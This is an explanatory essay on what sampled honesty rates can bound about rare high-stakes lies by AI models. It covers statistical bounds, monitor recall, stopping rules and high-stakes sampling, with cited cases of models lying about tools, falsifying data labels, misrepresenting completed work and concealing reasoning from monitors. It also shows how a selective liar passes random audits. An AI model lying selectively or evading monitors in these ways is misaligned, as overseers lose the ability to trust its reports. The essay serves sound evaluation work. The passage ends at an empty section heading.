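# What sampled honesty rates can and cannot bound about rare high-stakes lies

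## What a sampled honesty rate measures

A speaker's honesty rate is the share of their checked statements in which the checkers found no lie. People keep rough track of this for witnesses, suppliers and colleagues, and AI developers now publish it as a percentage for their models. Someone checks a small sample of statements and uses the rate to draw a conclusion about the many that nobody checked. That conclusion matters most when a lie would do serious harm, and such cases are usually rare.

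Suppose an AI assistant makes 10 million statements a year, and in 1,000 of them a successful lie would do serious harm. An auditor draws 3,000 statements at random, compares each with what the assistant knew, and finds no lies. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that the assistant lies in at most about 1 in 1,000 statements on average. The owner wants to know whether to rely on the assistant in the 1,000 high-stakes cases. Whether the average is relevant to those cases depends first on what the auditor counted and how the auditor classified it.

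### Lies, errors and records

A *lie* is a statement that the speaker presents as true while believing, or internally representing, that it is false. The assistant lies if it reports that a backup finished when it had just noted in its reasoning that the backup failed. An *honest error* is a false statement that the speaker believes is true, as when the assistant quotes last year's dosage table because it never saw this year's. Such an error may hurt a patient as badly as a lie would, but an honesty rate excludes it because it is evidence about competence.

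An *honesty rate* of 99.9% over 3,000 statements means that the checkers found three lies. A *clean record* is a sample, like the auditor's 3,000 statements, in which they found none. Both measures count only the lies that checkers find, so a checker who misses one lie in six can easily return a clean record on a speaker who lied.

A *high-stakes case* is a statement on which a successful lie would cause harm above a certain threshold, such as the assistant telling a repair crew that a steam line holds no pressure. The threshold is set in advance so that no one can redraw the category after an accident. The *high-stakes share*, *w*, is the fraction of all statements that are high-stakes cases. For this assistant, *w* is 0.0001.

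Statements are *independent* if, once the lying rate is known, learning whether one is a lie doesn't help predict whether another is. Answers to unrelated strangers may be close to independent, but an answer and the follow-up that defends it are not. Cases are *exchangeable* if their order and labels don't help predict which ones contain lies, so checked cases can represent unchecked ones. If the assistant lied only on Fridays, its statements would not be exchangeable across the week, and a sample from Mondays could not represent the other days.

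### Four choices behind a published rate

To measure an honesty or deception rate, researchers must choose what to count (statements, answers or whole conversations), which population to sample, how to draw the sample, and how to decide whether an item is a lie. Different choices can give the same model different rates.

Four measurements from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this. For its 2025 GPT-5 system card (the safety-testing report a developer issues with a model), OpenAI looked for deception in ordinary traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, does the same for the later GPT-5.4, with separate categories of misbehaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues put 30 models under pressure to lie. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside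 evaluator that looks for strategic deception.

| Measurement | Figure | Unit and number | Population | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 system card | Deception in about 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, 4.8% for the older o3 | Responses; no number given | Conversations representative of production traffic | Automated monitor reading the model's reasoning; precision 81%, recall 84% |
| GPT-5.4 in production | 206.8 per 100,000 for "Lying About Tools" | Assistant turns; a sample of about 700,000 | Filtered ChatGPT traffic, uniform draw | GPT-5 Thinking as grader, with access to the reasoning |
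| MASK | Lies in 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.0% for Grok 2 | Examples; 1,500 | Prompts that people wrote to induce lying | Comparison with the belief the model states without pressure; 86.4% agreement with manual labels |
| Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra | False data labels in 0.17% | Runs; 10,000 | One simulated research task | No scoring method in the card's summary |

The 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking is a rate per response, and a response can contain dozens of statements. If each response made 20 statements and each deceptive response contained one lie, the rate per statement would be about 0.1%. The rate per conversation would be higher than 2.1%. About 19% of ten-response conversations would contain a deceptive response if deception occurred independently across responses, and fewer would if it clustered in some conversations. The running example counts statements. MASK comes closest to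 that because each of its examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The choice of population can change the rate much more. The system card that reports the 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking also gives results from OpenAI's tests of the model on tasks it could not complete. The model answered deceptively in 17% of coding tasks with an obstacle, 11% of browsing tasks with broken tools, and 9% of questions about an image that OpenAI had removed.

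Williams and colleagues' "production traffic" is a selection of ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. The sample therefore doesn't cover firms that run their assistant through the API or give it documents to read. When the researchers replaced recent production conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts missed the later production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data.

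The rate also applies only to one version of a model over one period. The rate of "Lying About Tools" was 65 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4. For the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within a single deployment than between consecutive releases, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

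The wording of a single task can change the measured rate. In Apollo's test, Astra worked on a simulated study of AI welfare and falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of only 100 runs. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rates, partly because its testing window was short and partly because Astra often showed evaluation awareness, here a stated belief that it was being tested.

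Two people who sample the same traffic by different rules can get different rates. The clearest figures are for harassment, but the same mechanism applies to lying. Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns in production. On OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", the rate was 21%, about 330 times higher. Those prompts also came from production, but OpenAI had picked them because earlier models misbehaved on them.

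The challenging prompts also ranked models poorly. Among disallowed-content categories whose production rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, they predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases. A uniform random sample of old conversations, with the new model writing the next response, predicted it in 12 of 13. In its Astra card, OpenAI gives a similar caution about the coding-deception test, where GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. The company selected the tasks to bring out dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match those in production.

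### What the check counts as a lie

In the GPT-5 measurement, an automated monitor read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and flagged responses that misrepresented this reasoning or the model's actions. OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated its precision at 81% (about a fifth of its flags were false alarms) and its recall at 84% (it missed about a sixth of the real cases). If both figures held in production, the errors would nearly cancel, and correcting for them would change the 2.1% rate to 2.0%.

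That assumption is doubtful because precision depends on how common deception is in the material. If half of the test conversations had been deceptive, the two figures would imply that the monitor flags about 20% of honest ones, yet it flagged only 2.1% of all production responses. So the test set was either mostly honest or much harder to judge than ordinary traffic. OpenAI does not report the test set's composition.

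OpenAI's "deception" is also broader than lying as defined above. One of its categories covers a model deciding not to cite sources when its instructions require them. This was the only category in which gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, and in many cases there was no relevant source to cite. Leaving out a citation may break an instruction without asserting anything false. Among the categories Williams and colleagues tracked, "Conceals Uncertainty" (246.8 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4) sounds similarly broad, while "Misrepresenting Work Completion" (259.1) is closer to what the assistant's owner would call a lie.

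Ren and colleagues tried to isolate lying from error. Their definition requires a statement that differs from the model's belief, together with an intent that the receiver accept it as true. Belief is the awkward part for a machine, and they settle it by consistency. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers a *pressure prompt*, a situation in which honesty conflicts with some other goal, such as a request to draft a misleading press statement.
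2. The model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions that test whether the belief holds up.
3. A second language model translates each answer into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the position under pressure with the neutral one.

The benchmark counts an answer given under pressure as a lie if it doesn't match the model's belief. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate but gives the same wrong figure under pressure has made an honest error. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure. For example, some prompts ask the model to repeat a falsehood it has already told, and others ask it to invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims. The benchmark skips the belief questions when the prompt supplies the facts.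 Ren and colleagues wrote the situations so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but the benchmark doesn't test intent case by case.

How MASK treats evasion greatly affects the score. MASK does not record a lie when a model dodges the question or shows no stable belief, and its honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, so it scores 73.4%. But no model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of that score come from cases where the model neither lied nor told the truth. Evasion is harmless for some purposes, because a repair crew that gets a vague answer about a steam line will probably go and check it.

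The comparison dates from March 2025, and later models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%, against 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The digest also gives Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 80.0% on a test of whether it rejects a false premise in a question, so "the honesty rate" of this model could mean either number. The remaining 4.6% on MASK would still amount to 23 lies on a set of 500 examples, the size of the private set that Scale AI maintains for the benchmark.

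Checks can also become less reliable as models change. A monitor that reads a chain of thought works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The 84% recall from 2025 may well be too high an estimate for a 2026 model.

### Noisy and selective liars

Even with perfect checking and uniform sampling, an honesty rate is only an average, and two very different speakers can have the same one. A *noisy liar* lies at a fixed rate regardless of the case, like a colleague who embellishes one story in fifty, whether or not it matters. A *selective liar* lies only when the lie benefits him, for instance only above some level of stakes or only when unobserved, like a bookkeeper whose entries are all correct except the transfers to his own account.

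In the running example of 10 million statements a year, a noisy assistant that lies in 1 statement out of 10,000 tells about 1,000 lies a year, and one of them occurs in a high-stakes case about once in ten years. A selective assistant that lies in every high-stakes case and nowhere else also tells 1,000 lies a year, so it has the same lying rate, but all of its lies are in the cases the owner is worried about.

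## Computing an upper bound on lying from a truthful sample

The auditor found no lies in 3,000 statements, so the best-fitting estimate of the lying rate is zero. But an assistant that lies occasionally could easily have produced the same sample, so the owner needs to know how often it could lie without the auditor noticing. The simplest calculation assumes that the statements were drawn at random and that the auditor's check catches every lie.

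### The rule of three

Let *p* be the assistant's lying rate. A randomly drawn statement is free of a lie with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random draws all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An assistant that lies in 1 statement out of 10,000 would pass a check of 3,000 statements about 74% of the time. At 1 in 1,000 it would pass about 5% of the time, and at 1 in 500 only about 0.25%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which the chance of passing falls to 5%:

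(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With *n* = 3,000, the bound is 1 in 1,000. Over a year of 10 million statements, the clean record is consistent with up to about 10,000 lies.

The draws are independent because the auditor makes them at random. If all the lies fell on Fridays, the bound on the year's average would still hold, provided the auditor drew from the whole year.

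Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, with examples such as a surgeon whose record is still perfect. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations without deaths. In the published series of appendix and gallbladder removals they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, but the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They concluded that recommending an operation on the strength of one such series was premature or even irresponsible.

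### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method. If many auditors each drew a random sample and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of their bounds would lie at or above the true rate. The calculation doesn't show a 95% probability that this particular assistant lies in fewer than 1 in 1,000 statements.

Suppose auditors check 3,000 statements from each of 1,000 assistants. Ten of the assistants never lie, and the other 990 lie in 1 statement out of 900, slightly more than the bound allows. About 35 of the 990 will show no lies in the sample by luck, so the auditors will have about 45 clean records. The bound is wrong for about 35 of those 45, or 78%. The 95% guarantee still holds because it covers all 1,000 audits, not just the clean ones. The auditors compute higher bounds for the assistants they catch lying, so only about 35 of the 1,000 bounds are wrong.

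Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call this kind of confidence statement "rather contrived" because it refers to a set of experiments that nobody ran. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives a probability for the case at hand but needs an extra assumption.

The bound is also not an estimate of how often the assistant lies. An auditor who stopped at 300 clean statements would report a bound of 1 in 100 for the same assistant, ten times higher only because they had checked fewer statements.

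### When the check finds a lie

Finding one lie ends the clean record, but the auditor can still compute a bound. She looks for the rate at which a sample with at most one lie would turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05

With one lie in the sample, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 statements. With two lies, it is about 6.3/*n*, or 0.21%. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. According to *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009), the rule of three approximates its one-sided version, and no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to that rule.

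Many published intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If a sample of *n* answers contains no lies, the upper limit is then about 3.7/*n*. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 13 safety failures in 360 human-rated cases, with an exact interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. The one-sided upper bound would be about 5.7%. The Claude model in the study failed in 3 of 90 cases, which gave an interval of 0.69% to 9.43%, so 90 cases were too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 9% rate.

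The number of checks grows in proportion as the target rate falls:

| Target rate | Checks needed with no lie found | Checks needed with one lie found | Lies the bound still allows in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 10 |

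If a person needs five minutes for each check, 3,000 checks take 250 hours, and three million take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 working years. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra checks than lowering the target rate. At a target of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of clean checks needed from 2,995 to about 4,600.

A small sample will also almost never contain a very rare lie. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million, which normally will not appear when a tester generates ten answers per prompt. Even 3,000 draws would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a lie that rare.

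### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a statement of how probable each lying rate seemed before the check. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean statements, the chance that the next *m* random statements contain no lie is then

∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

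where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For a single further statement this is Laplace's rule of succession, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The assistant's next statement is free of a lie with probability 3,001/3,002. For the next 3,000 statements the chance is 3,001/6,001, about one half. For all the unchecked statements of the year it is 0.03%.

Tuyl and colleagues warn against a related mistake, treating 3 as an upper limit on the number of future events. Under the uniform prior, the chance of more than three lies in the next 3,000 statements is about 6%, so the 95% limit is four.

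The uniform prior gives almost the same 95% bound as the rule of three, and here it does mean a 95% probability that the rate is lower. But it is an odd description of anyone's beliefs. It gives even odds, before the check, that the assistant lies in more than half of its statements. Other priors turn the same 3,000 clean statements into quite different answers:

| Belief before the check | 95% bound on the lying rate | Chance of no lie in the next 3,000 |
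|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely (uniform) | 0.100% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative with more weight near 0 and 100% | 0.064% | 71% |
| Average rate of 1 in 10,000, held as firmly as if from 10,000 earlier statements | 0.023% | 81% |
| Even odds that the assistant never lies; otherwise uniform | 0% | 99.98% |

Someone who starts with even odds that the assistant never lies ends up 99.97% sure of it. This is mostly because the alternative implausibly puts nearly all of its weight on assistants that lie very often. If the alternative is instead an assistant that lies in 1 statement out of 10,000, the same record raises their confidence from 50% to only 57%.

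Winkler and colleagues found a similar spread in a medical case. A new X-ray contrast agent had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the rule of three put the risk at no more than 1.8%. An older agent had a known risk of 0.15%. When they built a prior around that figure, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, the bound fell to 0.11%. They argue that analysts should be candid about what they already know, because a deliberately cautious prior discards information.

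That is good advice if the earlier evidence concerns something similar enough, but for AI systems it may not. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of "Lying About Tools" roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a confident prior from the older model would have misled anyone assessing the newer one.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini worked on a harder version of the owner's problem: how to show that software in an aircraft or a reactor almost never fails. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

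Suppose testers run a program for *t*₀ hours without a failure. With a prior chosen to represent ignorance, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is the rule of succession for continuous time, and it gives even odds that the program will run for another *t*₀ hours. For even odds of another billion hours, the testers would first need a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

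A stronger prior can close the gap only by assuming the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. To reach 50% after the test, an observer needs a prior that already gives the program a 46% chance of doing so before testing.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered the development method's record as a source of confidence. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who knew nothing beforehand about its success rate should expect the next success with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, a developer whose last ten models all met a strict honesty standard would have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it with the eleventh. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but they expected the gain to be modest.

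Later work describes similar limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that for any fixed scoring rule and number of trials, there is a harm rate below which observing zero harms is not informative evidence of safety. Using more varied prompts doesn't change this if the trials are roughly independent.

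In their 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini explain that the limit depends on how much evidence someone can practically collect. They did not claim a fixed numerical limit, though readers often credited them with one. By 2011, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible.

The same is true of an AI assistant, whose statements an automated grader can check by the million. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 turns. If a sample of that size contained no detected lies and the grader caught every lie, the upper bound would be about 1 in 230,000. Littlewood and Strigini noted a similar problem in software, where once tests are easy to run, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct.

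### Correcting for missed lies

Suppose a check catches a fraction *s* of lies. A random statement then produces a detected lie with probability *ps*, and the same derivation gives

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*)

OpenAI estimated that its GPT-5 monitor has 84% recall. At that recall, finding no lies in 3,000 statements gives an upper bound on the lying rate of 0.12%, or about 11,900 lies in 10 million statements. The bound rises to 0.2% if the check catches half of all lies, and to 1% if it catches a tenth.

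*s* is an estimate. If a developer planted 50 lies and the check caught 42, the recall is 84%, but a 95% lower bound on it is about 73%. Using 73% instead raises the bound on lying to 0.14%. The combined confidence drops to 90%, because either of the two bounds could fail.

Recall on planted lies may also be a poor guide to recall on real ones. A grader that sees only the conversation can catch an assistant that contradicts itself, but it may have no way to notice an invented account of a private file. For lies of that kind *s* is close to zero, and no number of further checks gives a useful bound. Adding a second checker helps less than it seems to, because some lies are hard for every checker to catch. Two checkers that each catch 84% of lies would together catch 97% if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same hope of independence for programs that separate teams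 write to the same specification. Experiments with such programs found a much smaller gain than independence would imply, because some inputs are hard for every team.

### How stopping rules and dropped cases spoil the bound

The formula assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Suppose she wants to certify a rate of 1 in 1,000 and plans 2,995 checks. She finds a lie, so she extends the sample to 4,742 checks, where one lie would still give the bound she wants. If she finds another, she extends it again. An assistant that lies in exactly 1 in 1,000 statements would pass 5% of the time under the original plan, about 8% of the time if she allows up to one extension, and about 11% if she allows up to three.

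Restarting the count is worse. An auditor who begins again after every lie will eventually get 3,000 clean statements in a row from anyone who sometimes tells the truth. For an assistant that lies in 1 in 1,000 statements, this takes about 19,000 checks on average. (Stopping at the first lie and reporting a failure does no such damage.)

Developers have a legitimate reason to restart sampling if they have changed the model in response to the lie. The new version needs its own full sample, which can't include the statements developers used to correct it. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software, where a bad fix can introduce a new fault and only a long failure-free run after the fix gives confidence that it didn't.

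A reader can look for a dated plan that states the sample size. Without one, an unexplained sample size such as 4,742 is a warning sign, as is a phrase like "no lies since March" when the last known lie was in February. The number of earlier audits also matters. If a developer runs ten separate audits of an assistant that lies in 1 in 1,000 statements, there is a 40% chance that at least one finds no lies.

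Dropping ambiguous cases can do more harm than an extension. If the auditor can't classify 60 of her 3,000 statements and leaves them out, she reports 2,940 clean statements and a bound of 0.10%. If three of the 60 were lies, the correct bound would be 0.26%, and if all 60 were, it would be about 2.5%. The ambiguous cases probably aren't a random selection, because a skilful lie is more likely than a plain truth to leave the auditor unsure.

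The safe way to compute an upper bound is to count every unresolved case as a lie, or at least to publish the bound both with and without those cases counted as lies. *PresenceBench* is a good small-scale example. It keeps the one case in 360 on which raters disagreed, and it assigns no safety result to cases that nobody rated. Readers can compare the number of statements drawn with the number scored, and any gap needs an explanation.

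False alarms create a subtler version of the problem. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes an experimental blood test for newborns that produced its first positive after about 13,000 negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test never gave a false alarm, the baby would certainly have the disorder, but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13,000 cuts the probability to 4.9%. Flags for rare lies are just as sensitive to small false-alarm rates, so auditors have good reason to recheck each one. But rechecking only the flagged statements can lower the count of lies and never raise it, so auditors should also recheck a random sample of the passed statements in the same way.

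### What these bounds do well

If an assistant lies often and at random, even a small random sample is strong evidence. An assistant that lies in 1 statement out of 100 has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 3,000 checks that never miss a lie. At the rate of "Lying About Tools" in GPT-5.4, about 1 in 500 audits of 3,000 turns each would find no lies. OpenAI flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, and at that rate 142 responses would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

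People can use the rule of three without agreeing on a prior or on the speaker's motives, and anyone who knows the sample size can redo the calculation. If a new version of a model lies 1% of the time, an owner who checks 300 fresh statements after every update would have about a 95% chance of catching it in at least one lie. At five minutes per statement, each round of checks takes 25 hours.

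## From the average rate to the rate in high-stakes cases

The auditor's bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to the assistant's average over all 10 million statements, but the owner wants a bound for the 1,000 high-stakes cases. Those cases contribute so little to the average that the assistant could lie in every one and stay well under the auditor's bound.

### Splitting the average

Let *pH* be the rate at which the assistant lies in high-stakes cases, and *pL* the rate at which it lies everywhere else. The overall rate *p* is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

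*p* = *w* · *pH* + (1 − *w*) · *pL*

The last term can't be negative, so *w* · *pH* can't exceed *p*. Dividing by *w* gives

*pH* ≤ *p*/*w*

With *w* = 1/10,000 and *p* no higher than 1/1,000, *pH* is at most 10. No rate can exceed 1 anyway, so this bound rules nothing out.

An assistant that lies in every high-stakes case and nowhere else lies in 1 statement out of 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 statements contains 0.3 high-stakes cases on average, and about 74% of such samples contain none. The assistant passes those audits because the auditor sees only honest statements.

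Without some assumption linking the two rates, only the high-stakes cases in the sample constrain *pH*. If the auditor finds *h* of them and none is a lie, the upper bound on *pH* is the solution to (1 − *pH*)^*h* = 0.05. One case gives a bound of 95%, and three give 63%. A report on 3,000 clean statements would be much more useful to the owner if it also gave *h*.

| Upper bound on *pH* | Clean checks needed, drawn from all statements | Clean checks needed, drawn from high-stakes cases |
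|---|---|---|
| Just below 100% | about 30,000 | 1 |
| 50% | about 60,000 | 5 |
| 10% | about 300,000 | 29 |
| 1% | about 3 million | 299 |

The two columns describe almost the same evidence, because three million random statements contain about 300 high-stakes cases and the other statements don't help to bound *pH*. At five minutes per check, the auditor would spend 250,000 hours on the random sample and 25 hours on the direct one. Checking all 1,000 of the year's high-stakes cases would take her about 83 hours, a third of the time she spent on her 3,000 random statements.

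An owner who has only the random sample can still bound *pH* by assuming a limit on the ratio between the two rates. If the assistant lies at most ten times as often in high-stakes cases as elsewhere, the clean record bounds *pH* at about 1%. A limit of a hundred times gives a bound of about 10%, and a limit above roughly 1,100 times gives no bound. People who apply an average honesty rate to a high-stakes case are implicitly assuming a ratio close to one. They can't check that assumption using the sample, because it contains almost no high-stakes cases.

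### Finding the high-stakes cases

Sampling from the high-stakes cases requires a way to identify them, and *w* depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a rough comparison. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 random tool calls, which are single actions by AI agents such as running code or sending a message. About 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share of the assistant's statements were high-stakes, 3,000 random checks would include about 24 of them, and the bound on *pH* would be about 12%.

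But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is often harmless. A share of 0.8% would make 80,000 statements a year high-stakes. If only 1,000 of those could do serious harm, the 24 high-stakes statements in the sample would include an average of 0.3 that could, as before. Widening the category gives a tighter bound on a rate that matters less to the owner.

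Automated labelling helps identify high-stakes cases, though it misses many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) define an interaction as high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. A classifier can apply this definition before anyone knows how the interaction turned out. With 1% of low-stakes examples wrongly flagged, their best probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) found 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with found 55%.

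Suppose the auditor runs that language model over the year's 10 million statements. It flags about 550 of the 1,000 high-stakes cases, along with about 100,000 ordinary statements. She would have to sort through roughly 55,000 flagged statements to find 299 real cases. That is far fewer than 3 million, but she would learn nothing about the 450 cases the classifier missed. If the assistant lied in all of those, *pH* would be at least 45%, and she could still find no lies in the 299 cases she checked. The classifier could well do worse on real traffic, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous examples from their test sets.

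False alarms also distort estimates of *w*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. If the true share is 1 in 10,000, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary statements doubles the apparent number of cases.

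Labelling cases as high-stakes once the outcome is known is worse than labelling them imperfectly beforehand. Suppose the assistant lies in 20 of its 1,000 high-stakes cases, so the true *pH* is 2%. Four of the lies cause accidents, and a fifth accident follows from an honest error. Investigators who call a case high-stakes only if it ended in an accident will find a rate of 80% (4 of 5). A developer who decides afterwards that the 16 harmless lies weren't high-stakes will report 0.4% (4 of 984). Whoever labels the cases should therefore not know whether the statement was a lie or what happened next.

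### When harms are very unequal

A lying rate gives every lie the same weight. Suppose instead that a lie does $1 of harm in an ordinary case and $1 million in a high-stakes one. Four assistants might then look like this:

| When the assistant lies | Lies per year | Chance of passing 3,000 checks | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 statement in 1,000, regardless of stakes | 10,000 | 5% | $1.01 million |
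| 1 statement in 10,000, regardless of stakes | 1,000 | 74% | $0.1 million |
| 1% of high-stakes cases, nowhere else | 10 | 99.7% | $10 million |
| Every high-stakes case, nowhere else | 1,000 | 74% | $1 billion |

The assistant that the auditor is most likely to catch does a tenth as much harm as the one she is least likely to catch. The second and fourth assistants tell the same number of lies and pass the audit equally often, but the fourth does almost 10,000 times as much harm.

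High-stakes cases account for about 99% of the expected harm even from the two noisy liars. The first tells about 9,999 ordinary lies a year, which cost $9,999 in total, and one high-stakes lie, which costs $1 million.

Measuring harm instead of counting lies doesn't solve the problem if the sample stays the same. The fourth assistant does $100 of harm per statement on average. An auditor who samples 3,000 statements will estimate $0 if the sample includes none of its lies and $333 if it includes exactly one, so no sample of that size gives an estimate near the true average.

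Misbehaviour can also be concentrated in a few queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the same query to estimate how likely it was to produce a harmful one. They found that much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the few queries most likely to produce harmful answers. They note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a test can easily miss those few.

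### Test sets that nobody drew at random

So far the auditor has drawn her statements at random from the whole year. Few published tests sample this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, and 27.0% used such data for part of the set. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the benchmarks.

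One of their examples is a mathematics benchmark built from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Choosing questions because they are easy to check could bias an honesty test in a similar way. A checker can recognise a lie only if she can find out the truth, which is easier for a question about a capital city than for a report on whether a private payment went through. A lie about something easy to check would often gain little, because the listener could look up the answer too.

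Developers also collect cases in which earlier models failed, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds similar tests for emotional reliance and mental health. A set like this probably overstates the average error rate, but relying on it isn't necessarily safe, because it includes only failures that someone noticed and omits lies that succeeded without anyone complaining.

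Some high-stakes cases don't exist until deployment. Next year the owner might let the assistant release payments, and no sample of this year's statements would include a lie about a released payment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which replays past conversations with a new model. They suggest skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the skew, but say this would still fall short if old conversations don't sufficiently elicit a risk that comes from a new capability.

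They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered a prediction that no new kind of misalignment would appear in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, the smallest share they expected to detect. Their audit of production conversations found none. That is a strong result for common misbehaviour, but the owner's assistant could lie in just under 30% of high-stakes cases and those lies would still make up less than 0.003% of all its statements.

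A test can contain the right conversations and still differ from real use. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and production environments, such as the sampling software and the tools, and much less came from the choice of conversations. With a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

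### Reweighting and its limits

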